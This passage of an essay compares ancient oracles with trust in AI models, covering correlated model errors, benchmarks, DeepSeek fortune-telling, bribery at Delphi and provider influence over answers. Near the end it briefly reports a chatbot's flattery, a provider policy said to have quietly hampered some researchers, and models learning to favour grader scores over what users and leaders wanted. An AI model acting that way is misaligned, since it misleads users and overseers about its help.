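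The method works well against a language model that tends to agree with whatever the user proposes. A tenant can ask in one conversation whether a clause in her lease is enforceable and in another whether it is unenforceable. Two replies of "yes" cancel out, as two dead fowls do. Consistent replies rule out simple agreeableness, though the model may still be mistaken about the law.

### What a second answer is worth

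If a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and a consultant asks it the same question twice with independent errors, both answers will be right 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The answers therefore agree 58 percent of the time, and when they agree, they are right about 84 percent of the time (49/58). In the other 42 percent of cases they conflict, and the consultant knows that one is wrong but not which.

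A source with no information answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. If it answers the same question twice, independently, the answers agree half the time, and when they agree they are still right half the time. Agreement is therefore no evidence that a source has any information. If a source is worse than guessing, two answers that agree are less likely to be right than a single answer. When each answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, two that agree are right only about 31 percent of the time.

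These are averages over many questions, and the reliability of a particular verdict also depends on how common the condition being tested for is. Suppose one accused man in ten is guilty, and the source is right 70 percent of the time about guilty and innocent men alike. Out of 1,000 accused men, two independent readings would both give a guilty verdict for 49 of the 100 guilty men and 81 of the 900 innocent ones, so a man found guilty twice is more likely to be innocent.

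Shared errors reduce the value of a second answer. In a simple model, each source is right 70 percent of the time, and the second source copies the first in some proportion of cases and otherwise answers independently.

| How often the second source copies | Answers agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 58% | 84% |
| Half the time | 79% | 75% |
| Four times in five | 92% | 72% |
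| Always | 100% | 70% |

As copying becomes more common, the sources agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. This may confuse someone who sees only the answers, because two sources that nearly always agree look more impressive than two that often disagree. Diviners with the same training, or models built from the same text, can produce the same pattern without any contact with each other.

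### Asking the same model again

Asking the same model again in a new conversation is like having the same diviner read a second sheep. Random sampling may change the reply, but the weights stay the same. Suppose a tenant asks whether she may withhold her rent. The law where she lives forbids it, but the model has a 90 percent chance of answering yes. If she asks in two separate conversations, she has an 81 percent chance of getting the wrong answer both times. The model might be right about 70 percent of legal questions overall, but its errors tend to recur on the same questions, so two matching yes-or-no answers are not 84 percent likely to be right, as they would be if the errors were independent.

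Asking again is still worthwhile because it can expose an error. If the model's advice is to withhold the rent in one conversation and to pay it in another, at least one answer is wrong, and she knows to look up the law. If she gets the same answer five times, she has learned that the model answers consistently.

### Asking several models

Studies of AI models' mistakes suggest that another company's model usually doesn't provide a truly independent opinion, even though companies train their models separately.

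*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer. On one public set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A user who replaces two mediocre models with two good ones will therefore get fewer mistakes, but the good models may have a larger proportion of their mistakes in common.

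Models would sometimes give the same wrong answer by chance. If a question has four options, two models that choose wrong options at random will pick the same one a third of the time. Test writers also include tempting wrong answers, which may mislead both people and models. Still, recent studies have found very high rates of matching. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

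That study also took a majority vote of 15 models. Fifteen independent sources that were each right 70 percent of the time would give a correct majority on about 95 percent of yes-or-no questions. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Weak models may explain part of the shortfall, but independent errors would mostly have cancelled out.

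At least one of the 15 models had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, and the study concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. This result is much less impressive than it sounds, because 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer about 98.7 percent of the time, and nobody could tell from the guesses which person to believe.

Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise." The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77 out of a possible 1. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

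This overlap reduces the benefit of averaging. If the models' errors are equally large and have no constant bias, averaging *n* forecasts multiplies the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, where *r* is the correlation between the errors. With three forecasts and a correlation of 0.77, the variance falls to about 85 percent of one model's, and the typical error is only 8 percent smaller. With a correlation of 0.2, the typical error would be 32 percent smaller. Even an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.77 would reduce the typical error by only about 12 percent.

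Surprising events probably explain some of the correlation, since they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure comes from other research, which may have used questions with fewer surprises. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones could overlap more or less.

Most of these comparisons do not separate a mistake that a model always makes from an occasional slip. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that can. It takes five answers from each of two models and compares every answer from one with every answer from the other, which gives 25 pairs. It leaves out the pairs in which both answers are right, then calculates the share of the rest in which both answers are wrong in the same way. Suppose each model answers a question correctly twice, and both give the same wrong answer the other three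 times. Both answers are right in four pairs, and nine of the other 21 pairs match, so the score is about 43 percent. Two models that share a persistent misconception will score high, while occasional slips will rarely coincide.

A user gets the best second opinion from a source that would make mistakes for different reasons. The tenant would learn more from the text of the housing law, or from a local lawyer who has not seen the model's reply, than from three more chatbots.

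### Success on the wrong kind of question

If the story is true, Croesus's test showed only that Delphi could discover what a distant king was doing on a particular day. Herodotus says that Croesus ran the test so that he could then ask whether to attack Persia, a question that required a forecast and advice. The answer to that question was also ambiguous, since "a great empire" could mean Lydia as well as Persia, whereas "tortoise and lamb" could only be right or wrong. To test the ability he needed, Croesus could have asked the seven oracles about several wars that were about to begin elsewhere, insisted that they name the losers, and waited to see whether they were right.

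In late 2026, language models had an equally uneven record. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The answers, much like the answer to Croesus's cauldron test, had to be easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. A typical problem among the 50 they collected would take a world expert about a day or less. With access to the web and software tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Without the web it got 46.

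At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the specialists checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and the model was right. Anyone who tests a source against known answers runs this risk, and as sources improve, a growing share of their apparent errors will be errors in the answer key. The one problem the model missed gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and none of the five systems in the study solved it. The researchers ran each system only once on each set-up, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 89 percent.

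These problems were all already formulated, but Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist must first choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, the new problems that models suggest focus too much on details that people find uninteresting, and models are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. They have no measurements of this and say other researchers might have had different experiences.

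*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something close to it by showing models two proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The test has 92 pairs and uses experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher.

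In the same test, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Claude Opus 5.5, a later version of Opus 5, solved 46 of the 50 physics problems when it had web access. That score is no evidence that it can choose between research plans, though a physicist who had watched it solve the problems might well trust it to. Almost none of the models did clearly better than guessing on *TASTE*. The margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the scores are a poor guide to which model judges best.

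Models are better at some parts of what people call research judgment than at others. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model outperformed experts at designing experiments, where researchers can measure the results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A user could easily rely on a model for a judgment it makes badly without noticing.

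General rankings don't locate that boundary either. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score highest on an index that combines many tests, compiled by the research group Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither these two nor four other models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees when tried on tasks from the group's own work.

### Questions with no checkable answer

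Croesus could check the oracle's answer against what was in the cauldron, but Agesipolis could not check his, because no later event could prove that he had been right to refuse the truce. Xenophon says that an earthquake shook the Spartan camp soon after the invasion began, and some of the soldiers took it as an order to go home. Agesipolis replied that an earthquake before he crossed the border would have been a warning, but that this one, coming afterwards, meant the god was encouraging him.

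*TASTE* has a similar difficulty, since nobody knows which safety proposals will turn out to be valuable. It uses agreement among researchers instead. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in two pairs, and then revised their scores. *TASTE* compared the preferences of the two pairs, which had not talked to each other, much as Sennacherib did with his diviners. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 53 percent before the discussions to 68 percent afterwards. Some of the original disagreements had simple causes, such as a misread proposal.

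The rest of the rise to 77 percent came from keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. So the figure covers the easier cases and leaves out the harder ones, where good researchers disagree. The researchers could also share a mistaken view of the field, as the Assyrian diviners shared their omen lists. A model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right and still be marked wrong.

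The woman who has inherited a house with her brother has questions of both kinds. She can test the model on rents by describing ten nearby houses, without giving their rents, and comparing its estimates with a letting agent's figures. If all ten are close, she has some reason to trust an estimate for her own house, although a source that misses badly a quarter of the time would still pass about one time in 18. She can't run the same test on whether it is fair to make her brother wait for his money, because she has no list of family disputes with known right answers, and the model's record on rents is no evidence that it will judge fairly.

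## Why people kept trusting oracles that failed

In 415 BC Athens sent a large fleet to conquer Sicily, and two years later nearly all of the fleet was gone. The historian Thucydides writes that when the Athenians heard the news, they were furious with the politicians who had promoted the expedition, "just as if they had not themselves voted it". They were also angry with the seers and the oracle-collectors, who recited old prophecies from written collections, for encouraging them to hope for victory.

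Bowden calls the anger of 413 BC short-term. Twelve years after the disaster, Socrates sent Xenophon to Delphi for advice, and in 352 BC the assembly let Apollo choose between its two sealed vases. But Bowden also infers from the anger that belief in oracles needed constant renewal, and he thinks the consultation about the vases helped to renew it. Officials sealed the vases in public, any citizen could add his own seal, and the assembly heard the answer together when the envoys came home. Androtion, a contemporary politician and historian, reported the result as the god's response, although an Athenian had drafted the words.

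The Athenians of 413 blamed people, which also helped preserve trust in oracles. Thucydides mentions no anger at Delphi or Apollo. Kings in Greek tragedy regularly accuse seers of fraud or treason, so audiences were used to the idea that a prophet could be false while the gods were truthful. The answer of 352 could hardly fail, because Apollo told the Athenians to leave the sacred land untilled and they never found out what would have happened if they had farmed it.

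### How the Azande explained a wrong verdict

The Azande could see their poison oracle fail, because the two tests they used for important questions sometimes contradicted each other. According to Espírito Santo, Evans-Pritchard found that they blamed such failures on the wrong variety of poison, a broken taboo, angry ghosts or witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard called these explanations "secondary elaborations", meaning additions that protect a main belief.

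Each explanation made sense to people who already accepted the oracle. The poison came from a wild creeper, so a bad batch was always possible, and a chemist who gets an absurd result also suspects the materials before doubting chemistry. The taboos worked like the conditions for a medical test. If a patient eats before a fasting blood test, the doctor discards the result and keeps using the test.

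The Azande saw witchcraft as an ordinary cause, though to an outsider it looks like the weakest excuse for an oracle's failure. Evans-Pritchard compared the way they blamed witchcraft for a failed groundnut crop to the way people in his own society blamed blight. The Azande knew that termites could bring down a granary, and they used witchcraft to explain why it fell just when certain people were sitting under it. If witches could do that, they could presumably also spoil a test that was about to expose them. *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) describes the same reasoning among the Santal people of South Asia in the 1940s. When their tests for locating a witch disagreed, the Santal suspected that the witch was hiding.

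Some of these excuses could never be ruled out. An operator could test a doubtful batch of poison on another bird, but could not prove that nobody had secretly broken a taboo. Many verdicts could not be checked at all. If the oracle named the witch who had made a man ill, no later event could show that it had named the wrong person.

### Failures that nobody reports

Hong and Henrich argue that people mostly use divination to get accurate information and care whether it works. They asked 47 adults among the Yi, a farming people in south-west China, how often divination and magic worked. The average answer was 64 percent of the time, and only 9 percent said never. Villagers compared diviners to doctors, who also get some diagnoses wrong, so one failure did little to reduce their trust.

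To explain how such estimates could be too high, Hong and Henrich simulated generations of people judging a practice by their own experience, by what others told them and by whether others used it. In the runs they describe, the practice's true success rate was 10 percent. People's average estimate settled at 11 percent when they started with little faith in the practice and at 34 percent when they started with strong faith. The error persisted despite experience because each generation began with the same faith as the last.

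Unreported failures also raised people's estimates of how often oracles were right. If 10 out of 100 consultations succeed and people keep quiet about 60 percent of the 90 failures, a listener hears of 10 successes and 36 failures, which makes the success rate look like 22 percent instead of 10. Diviners have a reason to advertise their successes. Their clients may forget results that contradict what they believe, or may not want to seem disloyal to a custom that everyone else follows.

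People can also mislead their neighbours without saying anything. If a cure is worth ten times the diviner's fee, it makes sense to pay a diviner who has just over a one-in-ten chance of finding it. But a neighbour who sees a respected man pay may assume he is confident in the diviner.

Unreported failures do more than excuses to keep people trusting a bad oracle. Suppose a woman thinks that a true oracle is wrong one time in five, because of bad poison and broken taboos, and that a worthless one is wrong half the time. A true oracle is then 1.6 times as likely as a worthless one to give a right answer (0.8/0.5), and a worthless one is 2.5 times as likely as a true one to give a wrong answer (0.5/0.2). She starts out 95 percent sure that her oracle is true (odds of 19 to 1). In fact it is worthless, and eight of its next 16 answers are wrong.

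If she hears about all 16 results, her odds fall to 19 × 1.6⁸/2.5⁸, or about 0.53 to 1, so she is 35 percent sure. If she hears about all the successes but only half the failures, her odds are 19 × 1.6⁸/2.5⁴, or about 21 to 1, so she is still 95 percent sure. Although making allowances for failure slowed her learning, she stopped learning only when she didn't hear about half the failures.

Hong and Henrich say that modern science reduces this problem with randomised trials and systematic reviews, which count failures as well as successes. People who rely on reputation alone can be seriously harmed when it misleads them. A doctor in the region said that many patients tried traditional healing first and so reached hospital late, for example after their appendicitis had become acute.

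### A source with no apparent stake

Boyer (2020) argues in *Why divination?* that people find divination persuasive in the first place because of "ostensive detachment", meaning that diviners make a show of not deciding what they say. The verdict seems to come from a dying fowl or a crack in a bone, and the diviner only reads it. Listeners are therefore less likely to suspect that anyone's interests have shaped the answer. This matters most when the answer will hurt someone, as when a village wants to know who caused a death.

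Lack of bias is only part of what makes a source reliable. A fowl used as an oracle has no reason to lie about adultery, but it also knows nothing about it. Boyer's account explains why people may treat lack of bias as enough.

It also explains some of the appeal of AI models, which have no family quarrels or debts to repay. But this apparent detachment can mislead too, since a company with its own interests trained the model, and the model may just be agreeing with the user. In a later essay, *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, Boyer similarly complains that politicians use the phrase to avoid responsibility, by presenting a human process of debate and judgment as if it were an oracle. Science is far more reliable than entrails, so people can use even a good source this way.

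### Relief from anxiety

The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski thought practices like divination relieved anxiety when people faced serious dangers they could not control. On this view, a failed prediction need not end the practice, because the person had already received some comfort.

Hong and Henrich object that effects like this usually depend on people believing the answers. A general could encourage his soldiers with good omens only if they trusted omens. They also borrow the historian Lisa Raphals's argument that Greek generals repeated their divinations before important decisions, while a general who only wanted to raise morale would have stopped at the first good sign.

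The objection is convincing for armies but less so for private worries. In *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese graduate student preparing for an entrance exam reported that asking an AI model for her fortune made her less anxious. She called it a crutch and said, "I don't believe it's real." She was only one person, and she may have believed it a little more than she admitted. But the comfort may also have come from having something to do while she waited.

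### Fortune-telling with DeepSeek

She was part of a fashion that spread in early 2025 for telling fortunes with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Li and colleagues collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments about it from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network similar to Instagram, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. They used another DeepSeek model to sort the comments, and on a sample of 224, its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of two human coders.

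People asked DeepSeek about much the same things as visitors asked the oracle at Dodona. General fortune readings were the largest group, with 6,307 posts and comments, followed by love and marriage (3,411) and work, study and exams (3,195). Another 910 concerned health, pregnancy or periods. A newer subject, with 1,470, was computer games in which players pay for a random chance at a rare prize. Players asked DeepSeek for the luckiest minute to try.

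Many users told DeepSeek to act as a master of *Bazi*, a Chinese method that reads a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth. Some tried it out of curiosity, since it was free and their feeds were full of it. Others were worried about an exam or a relationship. Several liked that they could ask questions they would have been embarrassed to ask a human diviner.

About 43 percent of the posts and comments expressed belief in the readings, 18 percent expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Believers often judged accuracy by how well a reading fitted their lives. One student was impressed that DeepSeek suggested careers in finance and social media, because the student was already studying financial management and running a student media team. Another user wrote that it had "even predicted my dad has heart disease".

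Heart disease is common, so a reading that mentions it will fit many people. A long reading also has many chances to be right. If each of 20 statements has a one in ten chance of fitting a person, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will fit. People also tend to take general statements as descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch but told them that each sketch was individual. They rated the sketches as very accurate.

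Many users tested DeepSeek by asking the same question in new conversations, and some lost faith when the answers changed. One complained of "three tries, three different answers". Others compared several models and took agreement as proof, although models trained on the same *Bazi* books would tend to agree anyway. One user pasted DeepSeek's reading into Google's Gemini, which rejected it. When the user pasted that rejection back into DeepSeek, it agreed with Gemini, and the user concluded that Gemini knew more. Like Agesipolis at Delphi, this user had included one source's answer in the question to the other.

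People also shared prompts, the instructions given to the model. In most topics, between 10 and 25 percent of comments asked for, offered or discussed them. When a reading was wrong, other users often recommended a new prompt or a different model. Like blaming the poison, this left fortune-telling itself unquestioned. Some advised correcting DeepSeek until the result was right, which would eventually make almost any reading fit.

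The professional diviners objected that DeepSeek often miscalculated the birth chart on which a *Bazi* reading depends, and that it lacked spiritual power and so could replace only beginners. Only the first complaint can be checked, and anyone who knows the rules can do it. The diviners had a business to protect, and some of the hostile comments online appeared to be advertisements for human fortune-tellers. None of these objections casts doubt on the idea that a birth chart reveals a person's fate.

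Li and colleagues warn that people uninterested in fortune-telling would rarely comment on such posts, and that the platform promotes sensational ones. The seven-in-ten figure therefore can't be applied to Chinese users in general. But a newcomer to the platform would see the same selection of stories and might reasonably conclude that DeepSeek was usually right.

### Invented predictions

An experiment can remove this selection by giving everyone made-up predictions. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed sham astrology and personality assessments and played an investment game. Each then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half got favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones.

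People who received favourable predictions rated the validity of the AI predictions at about 5 out of 7. They rated personality psychology about the same and astrology 0.66 points lower. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, so whether a prediction was favourable affected ratings more than whether it came from AI or astrology.

People who believed the astrology predictions also tended to believe the AI predictions, though part of this link may exist only because some people rate everything highly. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that more analytic thinkers were more sceptical. They suggest that the Barnum effect made the predictions seem personal, but they didn't test this directly. The experiment shows that people can believe a baseless AI prediction, but it included no accurate predictions for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have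 trusted those more.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Croesus attacked Persia partly because Delphi had told him he would destroy a great empire, and his attack made the prediction come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied a small version of this problem with 1,305 people.

Researchers offered participants two boxes and let them take either both or only Box B. Box A always held one dollar. The researchers said that an AI system had already predicted each participant's choice. Box B held three dollars if the prediction was "only B" and nothing if it was "both". Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid one dollar more than taking only Box B.

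In one study, over 40 percent of people who were told about the AI took only Box B, compared with 15 percent of those told that a random generator had filled it. Many seem to have treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted, though no AI had predicted anything. The effect is not limited to AI. In another study by the same researchers, which used imagined situations, supposed predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than supposed predictions by AI.

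In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The system always predicted "both" for one group and "only B" for the other. Although it learned nothing about the players, its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent.

The rise in accuracy came from the group for whom the system always predicted "both". Suppose a man in this group takes only Box B in the first round. The box is empty, so he gets nothing and the prediction is wrong. In the next round he takes both boxes and gets a dollar, and the same prediction is now right. By the fifth round, 69.4 percent of the group took both boxes, as predicted. Someone who looked only at the scores would think the system was learning.

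The empty box explains this change at least as well as faith in AI does. Naito and Shirado point out that 30.6 percent is still twice the share they found with a random generator, and conclude that the AI's influence survived repeated failures. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people with the random generator made only one choice.

Outside the laboratory, a bank or police force that uses predictions often controls what happens next. The sociologist Elena Esposito compares algorithmic prediction to divination because both address a single person or event and intervene directly in that case. Traditional statistics, by contrast, describes averages. She warns that because of this intervention, even a correct prediction may be useless or harmful. If a bank refuses a man a loan because a model predicts that he will default, he can't build up the record of repayments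 that would improve his next score, and the bank never learns whether he would have repaid.

In *Algorithmic Divination*, the legal scholar Christophe Lazaro (2023) broadens this into an argument about power. He uses Esposito's term "de-futurisation" for techniques that close off possible futures while claiming to prepare for all of them. He also thinks data now protect officials from blame, as omens once did. In the ancient world, people blamed a wrong verdict on the interpreter and kept their respect for the god. Lazaro wants people to be able to explain their lives in their own words before an institution acts on their profile.

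His concern is reasonable, but the alternative to a model is usually a loan officer, who also makes predictions and turns people away. Lazaro himself cites evidence that AI lending systems discriminate about 40 percent less than human officers. A bank can also test a model in a way nobody could test Apollo, by lending small sums to a random selection of people it would normally refuse.

### When the source is usually right

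It is sometimes sensible to keep trusting a source after it fails. If a user has good evidence that a model answers 90 percent of a certain kind of question correctly, one wrong answer should hardly change her mind about it. The excuses for a failure may also be true. For example, several of GPT-6 Astra's apparent mistakes in physics were errors in the answer key. If the user thinks bad wording caused a mistake, she can test that by trying better wording on ten new questions whose answers she knows.

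Unreported failures can mislead people even when a source is good. If a model is right 90 times in 100 and people keep quiet about six of its ten mistakes, others hear of 90 successes and four failures. The model then seems to be wrong about one time in 25 rather than one in ten. That is a large difference for someone deciding whether to check a dose of medicine.

The Barnum effect is weaker when a model gives a specific figure, such as the rent for a house. But the same model can also write the owner a horoscope, and its accurate rent estimates may make the horoscope more convincing. People can also come to trust a model because it seems detached and comforting, whether it is right or wrong.

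Self-fulfilling predictions can become more of a problem as people come to trust a source, because more of them act on its predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a student will probably fail an exam, and after seeing the prediction she stops studying and fails. The prediction counts as correct even though it helped cause the failure. To find out how well the model predicts exam results, a researcher would have to record its predictions without showing them to the students.

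## Guarding the source against bribery and control

People could bribe priests and priestesses, but not the dying fowls or yarrow stalks used in some kinds of divination. Asking again did not protect against this, because a bribed Pythia would give the same answer every time.

### Payments at Delphi

In the late sixth century BC, the tyrant Hippias ruled Athens, and the Alcmaeonids, a rich Athenian family in exile, wanted to get rid of him. They took on the contract to rebuild Apollo's temple at Delphi after a fire, and gave it a marble front although the contract required only ordinary stone. Herodotus reports an Athenian story that they also paid the Pythia to tell any Spartans who came to Delphi, on public or private business, to free Athens. The Spartans were friends of Hippias's family, but they eventually sent an army. It lost, so they sent a larger one under King Cleomenes, and in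 510 BC Hippias left.

Herodotus wrote two or three generations later, and the people who told this story had reasons to like it. The Alcmaeonids' descendants could claim that their family had freed Athens, as Herodotus suggests, and the Spartans could say that a false oracle had tricked them into attacking their friends. A later account from Aristotle's school adds that Hippias's family was also friendly with Argos, Sparta's old enemy, so Sparta may have needed little persuading. The marble front was a public gift, and a grateful priestess might have favoured the builders without any secret payment.

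Cleomenes himself corrupted the oracle about twenty years later, according to Herodotus. Sparta had two kings, and he wanted to remove the other, Demaratus, who was rumoured to be illegitimate. The Spartans asked Delphi whether Demaratus was the son of King Ariston. Cleomenes had won over Cobon, an influential man at Delphi, who persuaded the Pythia, Perialla, to say no. Demaratus lost his throne and went over to the Persians. When this was discovered, Cobon went into exile and Perialla lost her office.

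The punishment did not restore Demaratus to the throne. His replacement, Leotychidas, remained king, and he is the king who lectured the Athenians about Glaucus and the stolen deposit.

Herodotus was hostile to Cleomenes. He portrays him as half mad, and says most Greeks thought his suicide was a punishment for corrupting the Pythia. Demaratus's descendants, who lived under Persian rule in Asia Minor, also had good reason to say that he had lost his throne by fraud. But the story is better evidence of bribery than the one about the Alcmaeonids, because it names both the go-between and the priestess, and because it embarrassed Delphi, which had no obvious reason to invent it.

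The third accusation comes from 339 BC, when Athens was close to war with Philip of Macedon. After a bad omen, somebody proposed consulting Delphi, and the politician Demosthenes objected that the Pythia had taken Philip's side. We know this from his enemy Aeschines, who brought it up in court nine years later to make Demosthenes look impious. Many of the jurors could remember 339, so Aeschines probably did not invent the remark, but his account is evidence only that Demosthenes made the accusation.

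Cicero took Demosthenes to mean that Philip had bribed the Pythia, but Philip had little need to, since from 346 BC he held two votes on the council that governed the sanctuary and the right to consult the oracle first. Athens fought him in 338 and lost badly, so if the Pythia had advised against the war, she would have been right, whatever her motive.

### The Sibylline Books in 56 BC

Rome kept its official prophecies, the Sibylline Books, under guard. Only a small college of priests could read them, and only when the Senate asked. This made it hard for outsiders to slip in a prophecy of their own. But most of the priests were leading politicians, so they often had a stake in how they interpreted the verses.

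In 57 BC, King Ptolemy XII of Egypt was in exile and spending heavily on bribes to get a Roman army to take him home. The Senate gave the job to the governor Lentulus Spinther, though supporters of the general Pompey wanted it for him. Early in 56, after lightning struck a statue of Jupiter, the priests consulted the Books. They found a verse telling the Romans to offer friendship to a king of Egypt who asked for help, but not to help him with a "multitude". A tribune made the priests read it to the people before the Senate had agreed to publish it, and the army did not go.

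The fullest account is by Cassius Dio, who wrote more than two and a half centuries later. In letters to Lentulus written at the time, Cicero calls the religious objection a pretext and says the Senate accepted it out of ill will and disgust at the king's bribes. Cicero was working for Lentulus, so he was bound to dislike the verse, and he does not quite say that the priests forged it. They could have done so with little risk, since the original Books had burned in 83 BC and few people knew what was in the replacements.

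That summer Cicero passed on a suggestion that Lentulus get around the verse by taking Alexandria with his army first and then bringing the king back without a multitude. Lentulus did not try it. In 55 BC another governor, Gabinius, brought Ptolemy back with an army, reportedly for 10,000 talents.

### Two sheets of tin

The Athenians had a much better safeguard in 352 BC, when they asked Apollo about the Sacred Orgas. This was land on the border with Megara that belonged to the goddesses Demeter and Kore, and the Athenians wanted to rent out its edges to pay for building work at the goddesses' sanctuary. Bowden translates the decree, which laid down these steps:

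1. The secretary of the Council writes the two options on two identical sheets of tin. One is to lease out the land, and the other is to leave it untilled.
2. In front of the assembly, a presiding official wraps each sheet in wool and puts both into a bronze jug.
3. He shakes the jug, takes the sheets out one at a time, and puts the first into a gold vase and the second into a silver one.
4. A second official seals the vases with the public seal, and any citizen may add his own. The treasurers take them up to the Acropolis.
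5. Three envoys go to Delphi and ask whether Athens should follow the inscription from the gold vase or the silver one.
6. When they return, the treasurers bring the vases back, and the assembly hears the god's answer and the text of both sheets.

The question named the land, so people at Delphi knew what it was about, but neither they nor anyone else knew what either vase contained. The vases never left Athens, so nobody at Delphi could open them. A Megarian could have paid the Pythia to say "gold", but only without knowing what he was buying. Bribing the envoys to change her answer would have been useless for the same reason.

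This was a sensible precaution in 352, because an army from neighbouring Phocis had occupied the sanctuary four years earlier. But the decree gives piety as its aim and does not mention bribery. Bowden thinks the procedure may have been normal in Athens that century, in which case the Athenians did not invent it because of the Phocians.

A dishonest official in Athens still had some chances to cheat. The man who drew the sheets might have felt a mark through the wool. A secretary could have written the same option on both sheets, though he would have had to explain himself when the assembly heard them read.

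The procedure gave no protection against the proposer of the decree, who wrote the options and whose name is lost with the first part of the inscription. He offered Apollo only two choices, so the god could not tell the Athenians to farm half the land, find the money elsewhere or come to terms with Megara. Sealing the vases made the choice between the options fair and helped end the argument in Athens, but it could not improve the options themselves.

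Sealing the options also threw away anything useful the Pythia knew. Suppose an honest Pythia who could read both options would choose the better one 70 percent of the time, and a bribed one would always choose the worse. With the options sealed, either would choose the better one 50 percent of the time. Sealing therefore helps only if somebody bribes her more than two times in seven, since 0.7 × 5/7 is 0.5. Athenians who believed that Apollo could read through metal would have seen no loss.

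### How a provider can shape a model's answers

The company that provides a language model already controls the source, so it does not have to bribe anyone. Like the fifteen priests in Rome, it can also have a stake in the answer.

The quickest way to control a model's answers is to change the hidden instructions it receives with each question. If they included "recommend our partner bank", the model would within minutes be recommending that bank to people who asked about mortgages, and they would not be able to see why.

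In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it respond in a particular way on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions. People noticed the change because the replies were irrelevant to their questions. If Grok had given the same slant only to people who asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer.

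Controlling an AI through training is slower, but it is harder to detect because it leaves no written instruction to find. In April 2025 OpenAI chose to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI did not intend to make the model more flattering, but the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

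A case from June 2026 is closer to the ancient stories because the company involved had something to gain. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic reversed a policy that had quietly hampered researchers who used its model Claude Fable 5 to build competing models. An open refusal would have been less troubling, because the researchers could have gone elsewhere. Researchers who get worse help without being told may blame their idea or the wording of their request.

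But providers do not have complete control. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes earlier work with OpenAI on the grader, the part of training that scores a model's replies. As training went on, models could increasingly favour replies that the grader would score highly over what users asked for, and even over what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. A company can therefore skew a model's answers by accident, and might not know it.

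The Athenian method can help here. Suppose a man asks a model whether to buy a subscription from the company that made it or from a rival. He can replace the products' names with A and B, toss a coin to decide which is which, and list the price and features of each. Unlike the Pythia, the model can still read the options, so its answer can draw on what it learned in training. But it may recognise a product from its features, and training may have biased it towards whatever its maker's product does best. The man also writes the two descriptions himself, as the unknown Athenian wrote the two sheets.

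### Letting outsiders in

Users cannot inspect a model's training, so they depend on others to do it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. When Anthropic announced one such arrangement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it admitted that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

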